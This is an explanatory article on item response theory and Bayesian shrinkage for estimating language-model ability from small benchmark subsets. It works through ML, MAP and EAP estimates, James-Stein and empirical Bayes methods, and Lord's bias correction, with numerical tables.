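# Bayesian shrinkage in item response theory and AI capability scores from small benchmark subsets

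## Ability scores and why a small set of questions makes them unstable

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that use right and wrong answers to estimate an ability nobody can observe directly. Psychometricians, who study the statistics of testing, developed most of it in the 1950s and 1960s as an alternative to counting correct answers. Many large-scale testing programs use it to construct and score their tests, according to ETS (2020), the American organization that runs the GRE. AI researchers now apply the same formulas to language models, with a benchmark in place of the exam. IRT is useful in both settings because it accounts for how hard each question is, so it can put test takers who answered different questions on one scale.

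With few questions, the ability estimate is noisy, and it is infinite if every answer is correct. Bayesian shrinkage is a common way to steady the estimate by pulling it toward the average of some population. When a language model has answered only a small part of a benchmark, whether shrinkage makes its score more reliable depends a good deal on what "reliable" means.

### Why evaluators run only part of a benchmark

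Running a whole benchmark can be expensive. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives June 2026 prices for one pass over SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks in which the language model reads files, runs commands and revises its work over many steps. One pass cost $715 with Claude 5, $760 with GPT-5.5 and $935 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. A team tuning a prompt or a training recipe pays this again after every change, and may do dozens of runs in a development cycle. At the same average cost per task, 20 of the 500 tasks would cost $29 to $37.

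Benchmarks made of short questions can be cut further. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a survey of evaluation costs, cites a 100-question version of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge that originally had 14,000 questions.

In computerized adaptive testing, an evaluator picks questions separately for each language model, choosing each one based on the model's answers so far. The alternative is to give every model the same fixed subset. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) notes that a fixed subset has the practical advantage of being available before testing begins. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) studies this approach on a single agent that kept changing. The researchers used past results to pick a representative set, then reused it in later runs. But a fixed subset cannot suit every model. Its questions may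 be far too easy for a strong model, in which case the answers give little information about how strong it is.

### Three formulas for one answer

The IRT literature calls a question an item. Each IRT model gives the probability P of a correct answer as a function of the test taker's ability, θ, and one or more numbers that belong to the question. The simplest is the Rasch model, after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, also known as the one-parameter logistic model or 1PL:

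P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

Here b is the question's difficulty. Ability and difficulty lie on the same scale, and the probability of success depends only on the gap between them, θ − b. A test taker whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. The probability rises to 73% when ability is one unit above the difficulty, 88% at two units, and 95% at three. The gap is the logarithm of the odds of success (the "logit"), so one extra unit of ability multiplies the odds on every question by about 2.7.

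The two-parameter model (2PL) adds a discrimination, a, which sets how steeply success rises around the difficulty:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

One unit above the difficulty, a question with a = 2 has a success rate of 88%, while one with a = 0.5 manages only 62%. The three-parameter model (3PL) then allows for guessing:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The floor c is the chance that a very weak test taker gets the question right, roughly 0.25 with four options. With a floor, the difficulty is the ability at which the chance of a correct answer is halfway between c and 1, which is 62.5% when c is 0.25, rather than 50%. Some analysts estimate c from the data, while others fix it. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) sets it to 1/k for a question with k options and to zero for free-response questions. Researchers currently use all three formulas on language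 models, and *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) fits each of them to answers sorted by language and subject.

The ability scale has no natural zero. Adding the same constant to every ability and every difficulty changes no probability in the Rasch model. In the 2PL, the unit is arbitrary as well. As *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, analysts therefore have to fix the location and the unit by convention. They often set the calibrating population's mean to zero and its standard deviation to one. An ability of 2 is then two standard deviations above the mean of whichever models supplied the data, and shrinkage pulls estimates toward the mean of those particular models.

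All three models also assume local independence. For a test taker of known ability, a right answer to one question is no evidence about the next, so the probability of a whole pattern of answers is the product of the separate probabilities. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measurement in AI, names ways this assumption fails, including when several questions share a reading passage or a prompt template. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) explains why it can fail even for a language model with no memory between questions. Two questions may both depend on another skill that general ability does not capture, and success on one then still predicts success on the other.

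Treating residuals, the gaps between actual answers and predicted probabilities, as independent when they are positively correlated makes an ability estimate look more precise than it is. Suppose a test has 20 equally informative questions whose residuals have an average correlation of 0.05. The variance of the residuals' sum is then 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95 times what it would be if they were independent, so the real standard error of the ability estimate is about 1.4 times the calculated one.

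### Calibration, then scoring

An analyst starts without knowing the models' abilities or the questions' difficulties, and usually estimates them in two stages. In calibration, a collection of source models answers the whole benchmark, and the analyst fits the question parameters to their right and wrong answers. In scoring, a new target model answers the subset, and the analyst estimates only its ability, keeping the question parameters fixed. ("Scoring" is the ordinary term in educational testing, and Briggs uses it this way in *Person Parameter Estimation in IRT*.) According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science*, the analyst keeps the question parameters fixed because they should contain no information from the models under test.

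*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* takes a less strict approach. It first fits a 2PL with guessing floors to the answers of all available models. It then re-estimates each model's capability from only the unsaturated questions, holding all question parameters at their first-stage values. The models being measured had therefore already helped to set those parameters.

One way to calibrate is joint maximum likelihood, which treats every ability and difficulty as an unknown and estimates them all together. If the number of questions is fixed, its difficulty estimates stay biased no matter how many test takers the analyst adds, although Stanford AIMS Lab considers the bias small for benchmarks of more than about 100 questions. Conditional maximum likelihood removes the abilities from the calculation, but it works only for the Rasch model. Marginal maximum likelihood averages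 over an assumed distribution of abilities, so the analyst has to make an assumption about the population before scoring any new model.

Calibration also needs many test takers, and AI researchers often have few. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) used datasets from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public record of agent evaluations, that covered between 13 and 38 agents per benchmark. Scoring still treats the question parameters as exact, and so does the derivation below.

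### The maximum likelihood estimate and its standard error

Suppose the target model has answered n questions, and let xⱼ be 1 if it got question j right and 0 if it got it wrong. Under local independence the logarithm of the probability of the whole pattern, the log-likelihood, is a sum over questions:

ℓ(θ) = Σ [ xⱼ ln Pⱼ(θ) + (1 − xⱼ) ln(1 − Pⱼ(θ)) ]

The maximum likelihood (ML) estimate is the ability θ̂ at which this sum is largest, that is, the ability that makes the observed answers most probable. To find it, differentiate. In the 2PL the slope takes a simple form:

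dℓ/dθ = Σ aⱼ (xⱼ − Pⱼ(θ))

Each term is the discrimination times a residual, the observed response minus the expected one. If the target model did better than a trial value of θ predicts, the slope is positive and the estimate must go up, and if it did worse, the estimate must go down. The ML estimate is the value of θ at which the weighted residuals sum to zero.

In the Rasch model every discrimination is 1, and the condition becomes Σxⱼ = ΣPⱼ(θ̂), which means the number of right answers equals the number expected at the estimated ability. Two language models with 18 right answers on the same subset therefore get the same ability estimate, even if one missed the two easiest questions and the other the two hardest. The 2PL replaces the count with a weighted sum, Σaⱼxⱼ, so the estimate also depends on which questions the language model got right. Stanford AIMS Lab concludes that anyone who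 reports plain accuracy as a summary of ability, on a leaderboard for example, is implicitly assuming the Rasch model and should check whether it fits.

The precision of the estimate depends on how sharply the log-likelihood peaks. Differentiating once more and reversing the sign gives the Fisher information, which measures how much the questions reveal about ability at a given level:

I(θ) = Σ aⱼ² Pⱼ(θ)(1 − Pⱼ(θ))

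The step from information to standard error is short. At the true ability each residual has mean zero and variance Pⱼ(1 − Pⱼ), so the slope has mean zero and variance I. Near the peak, moving θ by a small amount δ changes the slope by about −I × δ. The estimate therefore misses the truth by roughly the slope divided by I, and the variance of that miss is I/I², or 1/I. Hence

SE(θ̂) ≈ 1 / √I(θ̂)

This is a large-sample approximation, and it is at its worst with few questions and extreme results.

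Matching a question's difficulty to the test taker's ability matters so much because of the factor P(1 − P). It peaks at 0.25 when the test taker has an even chance of answering correctly, then falls to 0.09 at a 90% chance and about 0.01 at 99%. Guessing also reduces information. With a guessing floor of 0.25 and a discrimination of 1, a question whose difficulty equals the test taker's ability yields information of 0.15 instead of 0.25, because some right answers are luck.

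### Twenty questions

The arithmetic is easiest to follow for a subset of 20 questions that all have difficulty 0 and discrimination 1, with no guessing. Every question then has the same P, and for r right answers the ML condition is r = 20P. Solving for ability gives

θ̂ = ln( r / (20 − r) ), with I(θ̂) = r(20 − r) / 20

| Right answers | ML estimate of ability | Fisher information | Standard error |
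|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 5.00 | 0.45 |
| 15 | 1.10 | 3.75 | 0.52 |
| 17 | 1.73 | 2.55 | 0.63 |
| 18 | ln 9 = 2.20 | 1.80 | 0.75 |
| 19 | 2.94 | 0.95 | 1.03 |
| 20 | infinite | 0 | infinite |

One more right answer raises the ability estimate by 0.20 in the middle of the range, but by 0.75 when the score goes from 18 to 19 out of 20. The twentieth right answer makes the estimate infinite. When every answer is right, each residual in the slope of the log-likelihood is 1 − P, which is positive at any finite ability, so the log-likelihood keeps rising with θ and never peaks. When no answers are right, it keeps rising as θ falls, and the estimate goes to negative infinity.

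In the Rasch model and the 2PL, any all-right or all-wrong pattern produces an infinite estimate, even when the questions differ in difficulty. Guessing makes the problem worse at the lower end. If the 20 questions have a guessing floor of 0.25, any result of five right or fewer produces an estimate of minus infinity, because the model predicts more than five right answers at every finite ability.

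Perfect scores are also not rare. A language model with a true ability of 2.20 has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly, so it gets all 20 right with probability 0.9²⁰, or 12%. It gets 17 right 19% of the time, 18 right 29% of the time and 19 right 27% of the time. So in 87% of cases, chance alone determines whether its ML estimate is 1.73, 2.20, 2.94 or infinity.

The meaning of "chance" here depends on how the model produces its answers. If it samples them at random, it may answer the same question differently on a second attempt. Stanford AIMS Lab notes that an evaluator can then estimate the probability of success directly by asking the question many times, which an examiner can't do with a person. If the model always gives the same answer, repeating the question adds no information, and "chance" refers to which of many equally difficult questions ended up in the subset.

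The ML estimate has no finite mean or variance because it always has some probability of being infinite. A researcher who compares estimators by simulation therefore has to discard the infinite estimates, cap them or replace them, and the size of any advantage over ML depends partly on that choice.

More questions would help, but the standard error falls slowly. With 500 questions of the same kind and 90% right, it is 0.15, a fifth of its value for 20 questions. Harder questions would help too. Twenty questions of difficulty 2.20 would give this model an information of 5 and a standard error of 0.45, but a weaker model's score on the same subset would then be unstable. The remaining option is to add information from outside the answers with a prior, a distribution of ability assumed before scoring, which keeps the estimate finite. Stanford AIMS Lab considers this crucial for AI benchmarks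 because some models come close to perfect scores on easy subsets.

### Four things "more reliable" can mean

A claim that a method makes scores more reliable can refer to at least four properties, and the method may improve one of them while leaving another unchanged or making it worse.

The most direct is a smaller error. The mean squared error is the average squared distance between estimate and truth, and it splits into two parts:

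E[(θ̂ − θ)²] = variance + bias²

An estimator with a systematic bias can therefore have a lower mean squared error than an unbiased one. A variance of 0.55 with no bias gives an error of 0.55, whereas a variance of 0.30 with a bias of 0.3 gives 0.39. This error can be averaged over repeated tests of one model with a given ability or over a population of models. An estimator may have a much lower error than another across the population and still have a higher error for models far from the middle. Someone evaluating a single, unusually strong model needs the average over repeated tests of that model.

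Psychometricians usually define reliability as the squared correlation between estimated and true ability in a population. In simple cases, this equals the variance of true ability divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance. Suppose every test taker had an error variance of 0.2, the value for the 20 questions at an ability of 0. In a population whose abilities have a variance of 1, the coefficient is 1/1.2, or 0.83. If the abilities have a variance of only 0.25, it drops to 0.56, even though the questions and errors are the same. A high coefficient across a mix of old and new models is therefore weak evidence that the scores can distinguish three leading models.

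AI researchers more often check the ranking of models, which is closely related to checking a correlation. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) compares the ranking from a subset with the ranking from all the questions using Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Even random subsets, scored by ML with frozen question parameters, reached values of about 0.86 to 0.99. The paper describes this as a comparatively easy target because the same fitted parameters produced both rankings. Correlations and rankings don't depend on the scale of the estimates, so halving every ability estimate leaves both unchanged but may greatly change the mean squared error.

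Reliability can also refer to whether the stated uncertainty is accurate. A 95% interval should contain the true ability in 95% of cases. For 18 right answers out of 20, the usual interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate runs from 0.74 to 3.66, which corresponds to a success rate of 68% to 97% on these questions. Such an interval can miss the true ability because it is too narrow or because its center is in the wrong place. Any method that accepts some bias to reduce variance can therefore make intervals miss more often, even if it lowers the mean squared error. If every answer is right, maximum likelihood gives no usable interval.

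Many users want to know what a model would have scored on the full benchmark, not its latent ability. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) fits the 2PL and selects questions using one group of models, then judges each shortened test by how accurately it reproduces the full results of held-out models. Anyone can check a predicted full score by running the remaining questions, whereas true ability is known only in simulations.

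Measuring error in the predicted benchmark score also weighs errors differently from measuring it in ability. If the full benchmark consists of questions like the 20 in the example, raising ability from 2.20 to 2.94 raises the expected score from 90% to 95%, while an equal increase from 0 raises it from 50% to 68%. An infinite ability estimate makes the mean squared error in ability infinite, but it predicts a score of 100%, which is off by ten percentage points for a model that would have scored 90% on the full benchmark.

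## How a prior pulls an ability estimate toward the average

A prior keeps the ability estimate finite, but it also biases the estimate toward the average of whatever population it describes.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood of the answers at every possible ability:

posterior(θ) ∝ prior(θ) × likelihood(θ)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing the products by their total gives a probability distribution, the posterior, which describes what the analyst should believe about the ability after seeing the answers. If the prior is flat, the posterior has the same shape as the likelihood, and its peak is the ML estimate.

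Most analysts use a normal prior for ability, with mean μ and standard deviation τ. When calibration has scaled the source models' abilities to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the natural choice is the standard normal, with μ = 0 and τ = 1. Before the target model answers any items, this prior gives a probability of about 95% that its ability is between −2 and 2.

Allan Birnbaum, who introduced the logistic test models, first developed their theory without a prior. In *Statistical Theory for Logistic Mental Test Models With a Prior Distribution* (1967), he added one and worked out the posterior distributions, the ability estimates and their mean squared error. According to Swaminathan and Gifford's *Bayesian Estimation in the One-Parameter Latent Trait Model* (1980), he chose a logistic prior in his 1969 journal article on the subject because it kept the mathematics manageable. In the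 Rasch model, the standard logistic density equals P(1 − P), where P is the probability of answering a question of difficulty 0 correctly. This is also the likelihood of one right and one wrong answer, so the prior has the same effect as adding two such questions, one passed and one failed. Eighteen right out of 20 questions of difficulty 0 becomes 19 out of 22, and the posterior peaks at ln(19/3) = 1.85. A perfect 20 becomes 21 out of 22, with a peak at 3.04.

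A posterior is a distribution, but a leaderboard needs a single number. Swaminathan and Gifford explain that the best choice is the posterior mean if the penalty for an error grows with the square of the error, the median if it grows in proportion to the error, and the mode if all errors are equally bad. The mode is called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, and the mean is called the expected a posteriori (EAP) estimate. The psychometrician Fumiko Samejima proposed the mode in 1969. According to Bock and Mislevy's *Adaptive EAP Estimation of Ability in a Microcomputer Environment*, she did not consider the mean because nobody then had a practical way to calculate it.

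### The MAP estimate

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. For a normal prior, and leaving out constants, the MAP estimate is the ability that maximizes

ℓ(θ) − (θ − μ)² / (2τ²)

The second term is a penalty proportional to the squared distance from the prior mean. With τ = 1, the penalty is 0.5 at a distance of one, 2 at a distance of two and 4.5 at a distance of three. Ridge regression, a standard machine learning method, penalizes large coefficients in the same way.

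Differentiating gives the penalized score equation for the 2PL:

Σ aⱼ (xⱼ − Pⱼ(θ)) − (θ − μ) / τ² = 0

The sum is the slope of the log-likelihood, which is zero at the ML estimate. If that estimate is above the prior mean, the penalty makes the total slope negative there, so the solution is lower than the ML estimate. If the ML estimate is below the prior mean, the solution is higher.

For the subset of 20 questions with difficulty 0 and discrimination 1, a standard normal prior reduces the equation to

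r = 20P(θ) + θ

The ability estimate has no closed-form solution, so a computer finds it by repeated correction. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* scores language models this way, using a standard normal prior and the Newton-Raphson method. Each step divides the penalized slope by the curvature, which is the Fisher information plus 1/τ², and adds the result to the current estimate. The researchers limit each step to one unit so that extreme answer patterns cannot push the estimate too far. Starting from 0 with 18 right answers, the slope is 18 − 10 = 8 and the curvature is 5 + 1 = 6. The full step would be 1.33, but the limit cuts it to 1. The next estimates are 1.48 and 1.54, after which the second decimal stops changing.

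With 18 right answers, the MAP estimate is 1.54, compared with an ML estimate of 2.20. With 19 it is 1.81, and with all 20 it is 2.13. The perfect score now has a finite estimate because the log-likelihood levels off at high ability while the penalty keeps growing. Raising the estimate from 2.13 to 4 would add 1.9 to the log-likelihood and 5.7 to the penalty.

The estimate of 2.13 depends heavily on the width of the prior. With τ = 0.5, a perfect score gives 1.18; with τ = 2, it gives 3.18. For 18 right answers, the same two priors give 0.92 and 1.95. An analyst who reports a MAP estimate from a short test therefore needs to report the prior too.

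### The EAP estimate

The EAP estimate needs no equation solving. The analyst lays a grid of abilities along the scale, multiplies prior by likelihood at each point, and takes the average ability, weighting each point by its product. Here is the calculation for 18 right answers out of 20, with a standard normal prior and a grid spacing of 0.5:

| Ability | Prior weight | Probability of 18 right | Posterior weight |
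|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 17.6% | 0.5% | 3.4% |
| 1.0 | 12.1% | 4.9% | 21.1% |
| 1.5 | 6.5% | 16.8% | 39.0% |
| 2.0 | 2.7% | 27.5% | 26.5% |
| 2.5 | 0.9% | 26.4% | 8.3% |
| 3.0 | 0.2% | 17.8% | 1.4% |
| 3.5 | 0.04% | 9.6% | 0.1% |

The weighted average is 1.60. The result is more likely at an ability of 2.5 than at 1.5, but an ability of 2.5 is about seven times rarer under the prior, so it gets about a fifth of the posterior weight.

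Bock and Mislevy recommended this method for the microcomputers of the early 1980s because it requires no iteration and no derivatives. The computer stores each question's success probabilities at the grid points in advance, then adds up their logarithms as answers arrive. Bock and Mislevy's simulations used evenly spaced points within three standard deviations of the mean. For real populations, they suggested having about 80 points available within four standard deviations. The grid also allows a prior of any shape, including one estimated from data.

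The next table compares the three estimates for the 20-question subset. The last column is the standard error of the MAP estimate, 1/√(I(θ) + 1/τ²).

| Right answers | ML | MAP | EAP | Standard error of MAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.41 |
| 15 | 1.10 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| 17 | 1.73 | 1.30 | 1.35 | 0.48 |
| 18 | 2.20 | 1.54 | 1.60 | 0.51 |
| 19 | 2.94 | 1.81 | 1.88 | 0.54 |
| 20 | infinite | 2.13 | 2.21 | 0.59 |

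The nineteenth right answer raises the MAP estimate by 0.27, compared with 0.75 for the ML estimate. For strong results, EAP is slightly higher than MAP because the posterior has a longer tail on the high side, which raises the mean more than the mode. The difference is small compared with the standard error. Bock and Mislevy considered EAP the more stable of the two when a test taker has answered only a few questions.

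### A weighted average

A simple approximation shows what determines the size of the pull. Suppose the ML estimate θ̂ has a normal error with a known variance s², so that the log-likelihood is a parabola around θ̂. The penalized score equation becomes

(θ̂ − θ) / s² = (θ − μ) / τ²

and its solution is

θ* = λθ̂ + (1 − λ)μ, where λ = τ² / (τ² + s²)

The shrunken estimate θ* is a weighted average of the test result and the prior mean, with weight λ on the test result. If the test is precise, s² is small and λ is close to 1. If the test is noisy or the population varies little, the prior mean gets more weight. *Shrink Responsibly* (Hull and Kolesár, 2026), a review of these methods for economists, describes the same weight in terms of precision, the inverse of variance. The posterior precision is the sum of the prior's precision and the test's, and λ is the test's share of that sum.

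The formula works well in the middle of the scale. For 15 right answers, λ is 0.79 and the formula gives 0.87, close to the exact MAP estimate of 0.88. For 18 right, s² is 0.56 and λ is 0.64, so the formula shrinks the estimate too much, to 1.41 instead of the exact 1.54. For 19 right it gives 1.43 instead of 1.81, and it fails for a perfect result. The log-likelihood of a near-perfect result falls steeply toward lower abilities and is almost flat toward higher ones. A parabola misses the steep fall, which limits how far the prior can pull the estimate down.

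Educational testing had this formula before it had IRT. The American psychologist Truman Kelley estimated a person's true score, the average they would get over many repetitions of the test, from a single observed score X:

estimated true score = ρ²X + (1 − ρ²) × (population mean)

Here ρ² is the reliability coefficient, which equals τ²/(τ² + s²) in this notation, so Kelley's weight is λ. Brennan (2012) notes in *Regressed Score Estimates and Inconsistencies with Classical Test Theory* that everyone gets the population mean if reliability is zero and keeps their observed score if it is one.

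Brennan is wary of the formula because a person belongs to many groups, and each group's mean produces a different estimate. If reliability is 0.8, someone who scores 70 in a group with a mean of 60 gets an estimate of 68, while someone who scores 72 in a group with a mean of 50 gets 67.6, so the lower scorer gets the higher estimate. An analyst faces the same choice with language models and could pull a small open-weight model's estimate toward the average of all models or the average of small ones.

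Brennan also objects to the usual argument for shrinking, which is that it reduces error variance. The error of an observed score is measurement error, the deviation from the person's own true score. The error of Kelley's estimate is prediction error, and it depends on the true score, with estimates tending to be too low for strong test takers and too high for weak ones. Because the two variances describe different kinds of error, Brennan doubts that a smaller variance is enough reason to prefer the shrunken score. Whether that matters depends on whether the user cares about the average error across a population or about one test taker.

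### When shrinkage helps one test taker

Take a test taker with a fixed true ability θ, at a distance d = θ − μ from the prior mean, and imagine many repetitions of the test. Under the normal approximation, the ML estimate has no bias and a variance of s². The shrunken estimate multiplies the noise by λ, so its variance is λ²s². On average it falls short of the true distance by (1 − λ)d, which is its bias. Its mean squared error is therefore

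λ²s² + (1 − λ)²d²

Shrinkage helps if this is less than s². Moving the variance term to the other side gives

(1 − λ)²d² < (1 − λ²)s²

Since 1 − λ² = (1 − λ)(1 + λ), dividing by (1 − λ)² leaves

d² < s² × (1 + λ) / (1 − λ)

Putting in λ = τ²/(τ² + s²) turns the fraction into (2τ² + s²)/s², and the condition becomes

d² < 2τ² + s²

Hull and Kolesár state the same condition in population standard deviations. With τ = 1 and s = 0.75, the standard error for 18 right answers out of 20, shrinkage lowers the mean squared error for test takers within √2.56, or about 1.6, standard deviations of the prior mean. For a test taker exactly at the mean, the error falls from 0.56 to 0.23. With shrinkage, the error is 0.36 at one standard deviation from the mean, 0.74 at two, and 1.38 at three, which is about two and a half times the error without shrinkage.

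A noisier test widens the range of abilities over which shrinkage helps, because there is more noise to remove. Even with an almost perfectly precise test, shrinkage helps up to √2, or 1.41, standard deviations from the average. Beyond that it does harm, but very little, because λ is close to 1 for such a test.

The limit of 1.6 comes from an approximation that shrinks strong results too much. For a language model with a true ability of 2.20, the approximation predicts a mean squared error of 0.85. Weighting the exact MAP estimates by the probability of each number of right answers gives an average estimate of 1.56, a bias of −0.63, a variance of 0.12 and a mean squared error of 0.51. ML has no finite error because a perfect result gives an infinite estimate. If the analyst counts a perfect result as 19.5 right out of 20, ML's error is 0.57. With that convention, MAP stops helping at an ability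 of about 2.3, and at an ability of 3 its error is 1.41, against 0.40 for ML. The formula correctly predicts that MAP does worse than ML above some ability, but the exact limit depends on the questions and on how the analyst handles perfect scores.

### The average gain when the prior is right

An average over the population gives a more favorable picture. If abilities really have mean μ and variance τ², the average of d² is τ², and the average error of the shrunken estimate simplifies to

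λ²s² + (1 − λ)²τ² = λs²

This is always less than s². With λ = 0.64, the average error drops by 36%. If abilities are normally distributed, about 89% of test takers are within the limit of 1.6 standard deviations, and shrinkage makes their estimates more accurate. It makes estimates less accurate for the other 11%, who include the strongest test takers.

Bock and Mislevy note that if the prior and the IRT model are both correct, no estimator has a smaller mean squared error over the population than the expected a posteriori (EAP) estimate. They add that EAP is biased at every ability except the population mean. An analyst could remove most of this bias by dividing the estimate's distance from the mean by the reliability coefficient, but this would increase the mean squared error.

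Swaminathan and Gifford measured the gain in a simulation. They generated answers from 20 or 50 test takers to tests of 15 to 50 questions using the Rasch model, then estimated the abilities with the true difficulties known. With few test takers and few questions, the mean squared error of ML was almost four times that of their Bayesian method. When they also had to estimate the difficulties, the ML error was sometimes ten times the Bayesian error. The Bayesian estimates also correlated somewhat better with the true abilities on the small datasets, but there was hardly any difference on the larger ones.

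Swaminathan and Gifford tested the Bayesian method under ideal conditions to see what it could do. They drew the abilities from a standard normal distribution and set the prior to match, so, as they acknowledge, the method's success was not surprising. The method still did better in their early trials with non-normal abilities and poorly chosen priors, but they reported no figures for these.

### James-Stein and empirical Bayes

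The average gain seems to require knowing the population. James and Stein, in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, showed in 1961 that it does not, provided there are at least three quantities to estimate. Suppose there are k independent measurements X₁ to Xₖ, each with a normal error of variance 1, and let S be the sum of their squared distances from any fixed point μ. The James-Stein estimator is

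μ + (1 − (k − 2)/S)(Xᵢ − μ)

The James-Stein estimator has a lower total expected squared error than the raw measurements, whatever the true values are. The raw measurements have a total error of k, while the estimator's total error is 2 if every true value equals μ and rises toward k as the true values move away from μ. With only one or two quantities, no estimator has a lower error than the raw measurements for all true values.

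*Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) explains the formula as a Bayesian estimate with a prior variance learned from the data. With s² = 1, the ideal weight on the prior mean is 1/(1 + τ²). An unbiased estimate of that weight is (k − 2)/S, and substituting it gives the James-Stein estimator. If the true values are widely spread, the measurements are too, so S is large and the estimated weight on the prior mean is small.

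Estimating the prior from the data in this way is called empirical Bayes. In the simplest version, the analyst estimates τ² by subtracting the average squared standard error from the variance of the raw estimates. Hull and Kolesár apply this to schools' effects on test scores in the Charlotte-Mecklenburg school district in North Carolina. For elementary schools, subtracting the noise variance reduced the standard deviation from 0.121 to 0.109, and the average weight on a school's own result was 0.81. They estimate that shrinkage reduced the mean squared error by 24%. The subtraction is unreliable with few units and can give a negative variance. Swaminathan and Gifford mention two teams that had used empirical Bayes to estimate abilities in the Rasch model by 1978.

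Efron and Morris used the batting averages of 18 baseball players after 45 at-bats each in the 1970 season to predict their averages for the rest of the season. They rescaled the averages to give them equal error variances, then shrank them toward the group mean, giving each player's own record a weight of only 0.21. Shrinkage reduced the total squared error from 17.56 to 5.01 and improved the predictions for 15 of the 18 players, but not for the other three.

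Roberto Clemente, whom Efron and Morris had deliberately included as an unusually good hitter, was one of the three exceptions. He had batted .400, the shrunken prediction was .290, and he went on to bat .346. To reduce the error for such players, Efron and Morris also tried an estimator that limits how far shrinkage can move any player's estimate, in this case to about two-thirds of a standard error. It predicted .351 for Clemente. By their calculation, it lowers the largest expected error for a single player from 4.60 times that of the raw average to 1.52 times, while keeping 80% of the reduction in total error from shrinkage. On these data, however, the limit increased the largest error, which was for Munson, a player who had started at .178 and then batted .316.

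The James-Stein result offers no guarantee to an evaluator who scores one new language model, because there is only one ability to estimate and no other models' errors to average with its own. Any gain from shrinkage then depends on the new model being typical of the population behind the prior. Hull and Kolesár advise researchers estimating one particular teacher's effect to use ordinary regression without shrinkage, since its expected error does not grow for outliers. That advice is harder to follow on a short test, where the maximum likelihood estimate may be infinite. One alternative is Warm's weighted likelihood estimate, which stays finite without a population prior.

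Without assuming a normal population, Hull and Kolesár also find that shrinkage lowers the average error for a fixed group of units if outliers do not have larger standard errors than the rest. A short test of medium difficulty, such as the 20-question subset, does not meet this condition because its standard errors are larger for the strongest test takers. Shrinkage can still lower the average error for its test takers, depending on how extreme the outliers are.

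### How the pull fades as questions are added

The prior adds a fixed amount of information, 1/τ², while each new question adds more to the likelihood. A standard normal prior contributes one unit, as much as four questions of discrimination 1 if the test taker has an even chance of answering each correctly, or about 11 if the chance is 90%. The prior therefore strongly influences a strong model's score from 20 fairly easy questions.

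The table below uses more questions of the same kind, with difficulty 0 and discrimination 1. When 90% of the answers are right, the ML estimate is 2.20 at every test length.

| Questions | MAP, 90% right | Pull below ML | Standard error of ML | MAP, all right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.54 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 2.13 |
| 100 | 1.99 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 3.36 |
| 500 | 2.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 4.67 |

With n questions, the pull shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n and the standard error roughly in proportion to 1/√n. The two are almost the same size at 20 questions, but at 500 the pull is about a third of the standard error. After a perfect score, however, the prior matters no matter how long the test is, because the likelihood has no peak. A test with 25 times as many questions only raises the estimate from 2.13 to 4.67.

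The pull also fades faster when the questions discriminate better, because information grows with the square of discrimination. Bock and Mislevy simulated an adaptive test with questions modeled on a vocabulary test from the US military's aptitude battery. After 20 questions, the posterior was almost indistinguishable from the likelihood. The posterior standard deviation was about 0.25, which corresponds to 16 units of information, only one of which came from the prior. In a larger set of simulations, they continued each test until the posterior standard deviation reached 0.3, which took about 25 questions on average. The bias was then at most about 0.1 standard deviations for 95% of the population and was appreciable only for more extreme abilities.

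## Corrections that need no population prior, and results from short human tests

The maximum likelihood (ML) estimate is biased away from the middle of the test, the opposite direction to shrinkage. The best-known correction for this bias also gives a finite estimate for a perfect score. It uses only the question parameters, so the analyst doesn't have to decide which population the test taker belongs to.

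### Why ML estimates are too extreme

On the subset of 20 questions with difficulty 0 and discrimination 1, a test taker with a true ability of 2.20 gets 18 right on average. One extra right answer raises the ML estimate by 0.75, to 2.94, while one fewer lowers it by only 0.46, to 1.73. The average of those two estimates is 2.34, which is above the true ability. The share of right answers is an unbiased estimate of the success rate, but ability is the logarithm of the odds, which rises more and more steeply as the success rate approaches 100%. For test takers far below the questions' difficulty, the same asymmetry makes the estimate too low.

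Lord (1981), in *Unbiased Estimators of Ability Parameters, and of Their Parallel-Forms Reliability*, worked out the size of this bias for known question parameters, and published the result in a journal in 1983. The derivation starts from the slope of the log-likelihood, S(θ), which is zero at the ML estimate. In the Rasch model and the 2PL, the slope of S is −I(θ), where I is the Fisher information. Let J(θ) be the rate at which the information changes with ability. Expanding S around the true ability gives

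0 = S(θ̂) ≈ S(θ) − I(θ)(θ̂ − θ) − ½ J(θ)(θ̂ − θ)²

Over many repetitions of the test, S(θ) averages zero and (θ̂ − θ)² averages about 1/I(θ). What remains is

bias ≈ −J(θ) / (2 I(θ)²)

At abilities above the peak of the information, J is negative and the bias is positive. Below the peak the signs reverse, and at the peak the bias is zero. For 20 questions of equal difficulty, the formula gives a bias of 0.07 at an ability of 1.10 and 0.22 at 2.20. The bias is inversely proportional to the number of questions, so with 500 questions it would be less than 0.01 at 2.20.

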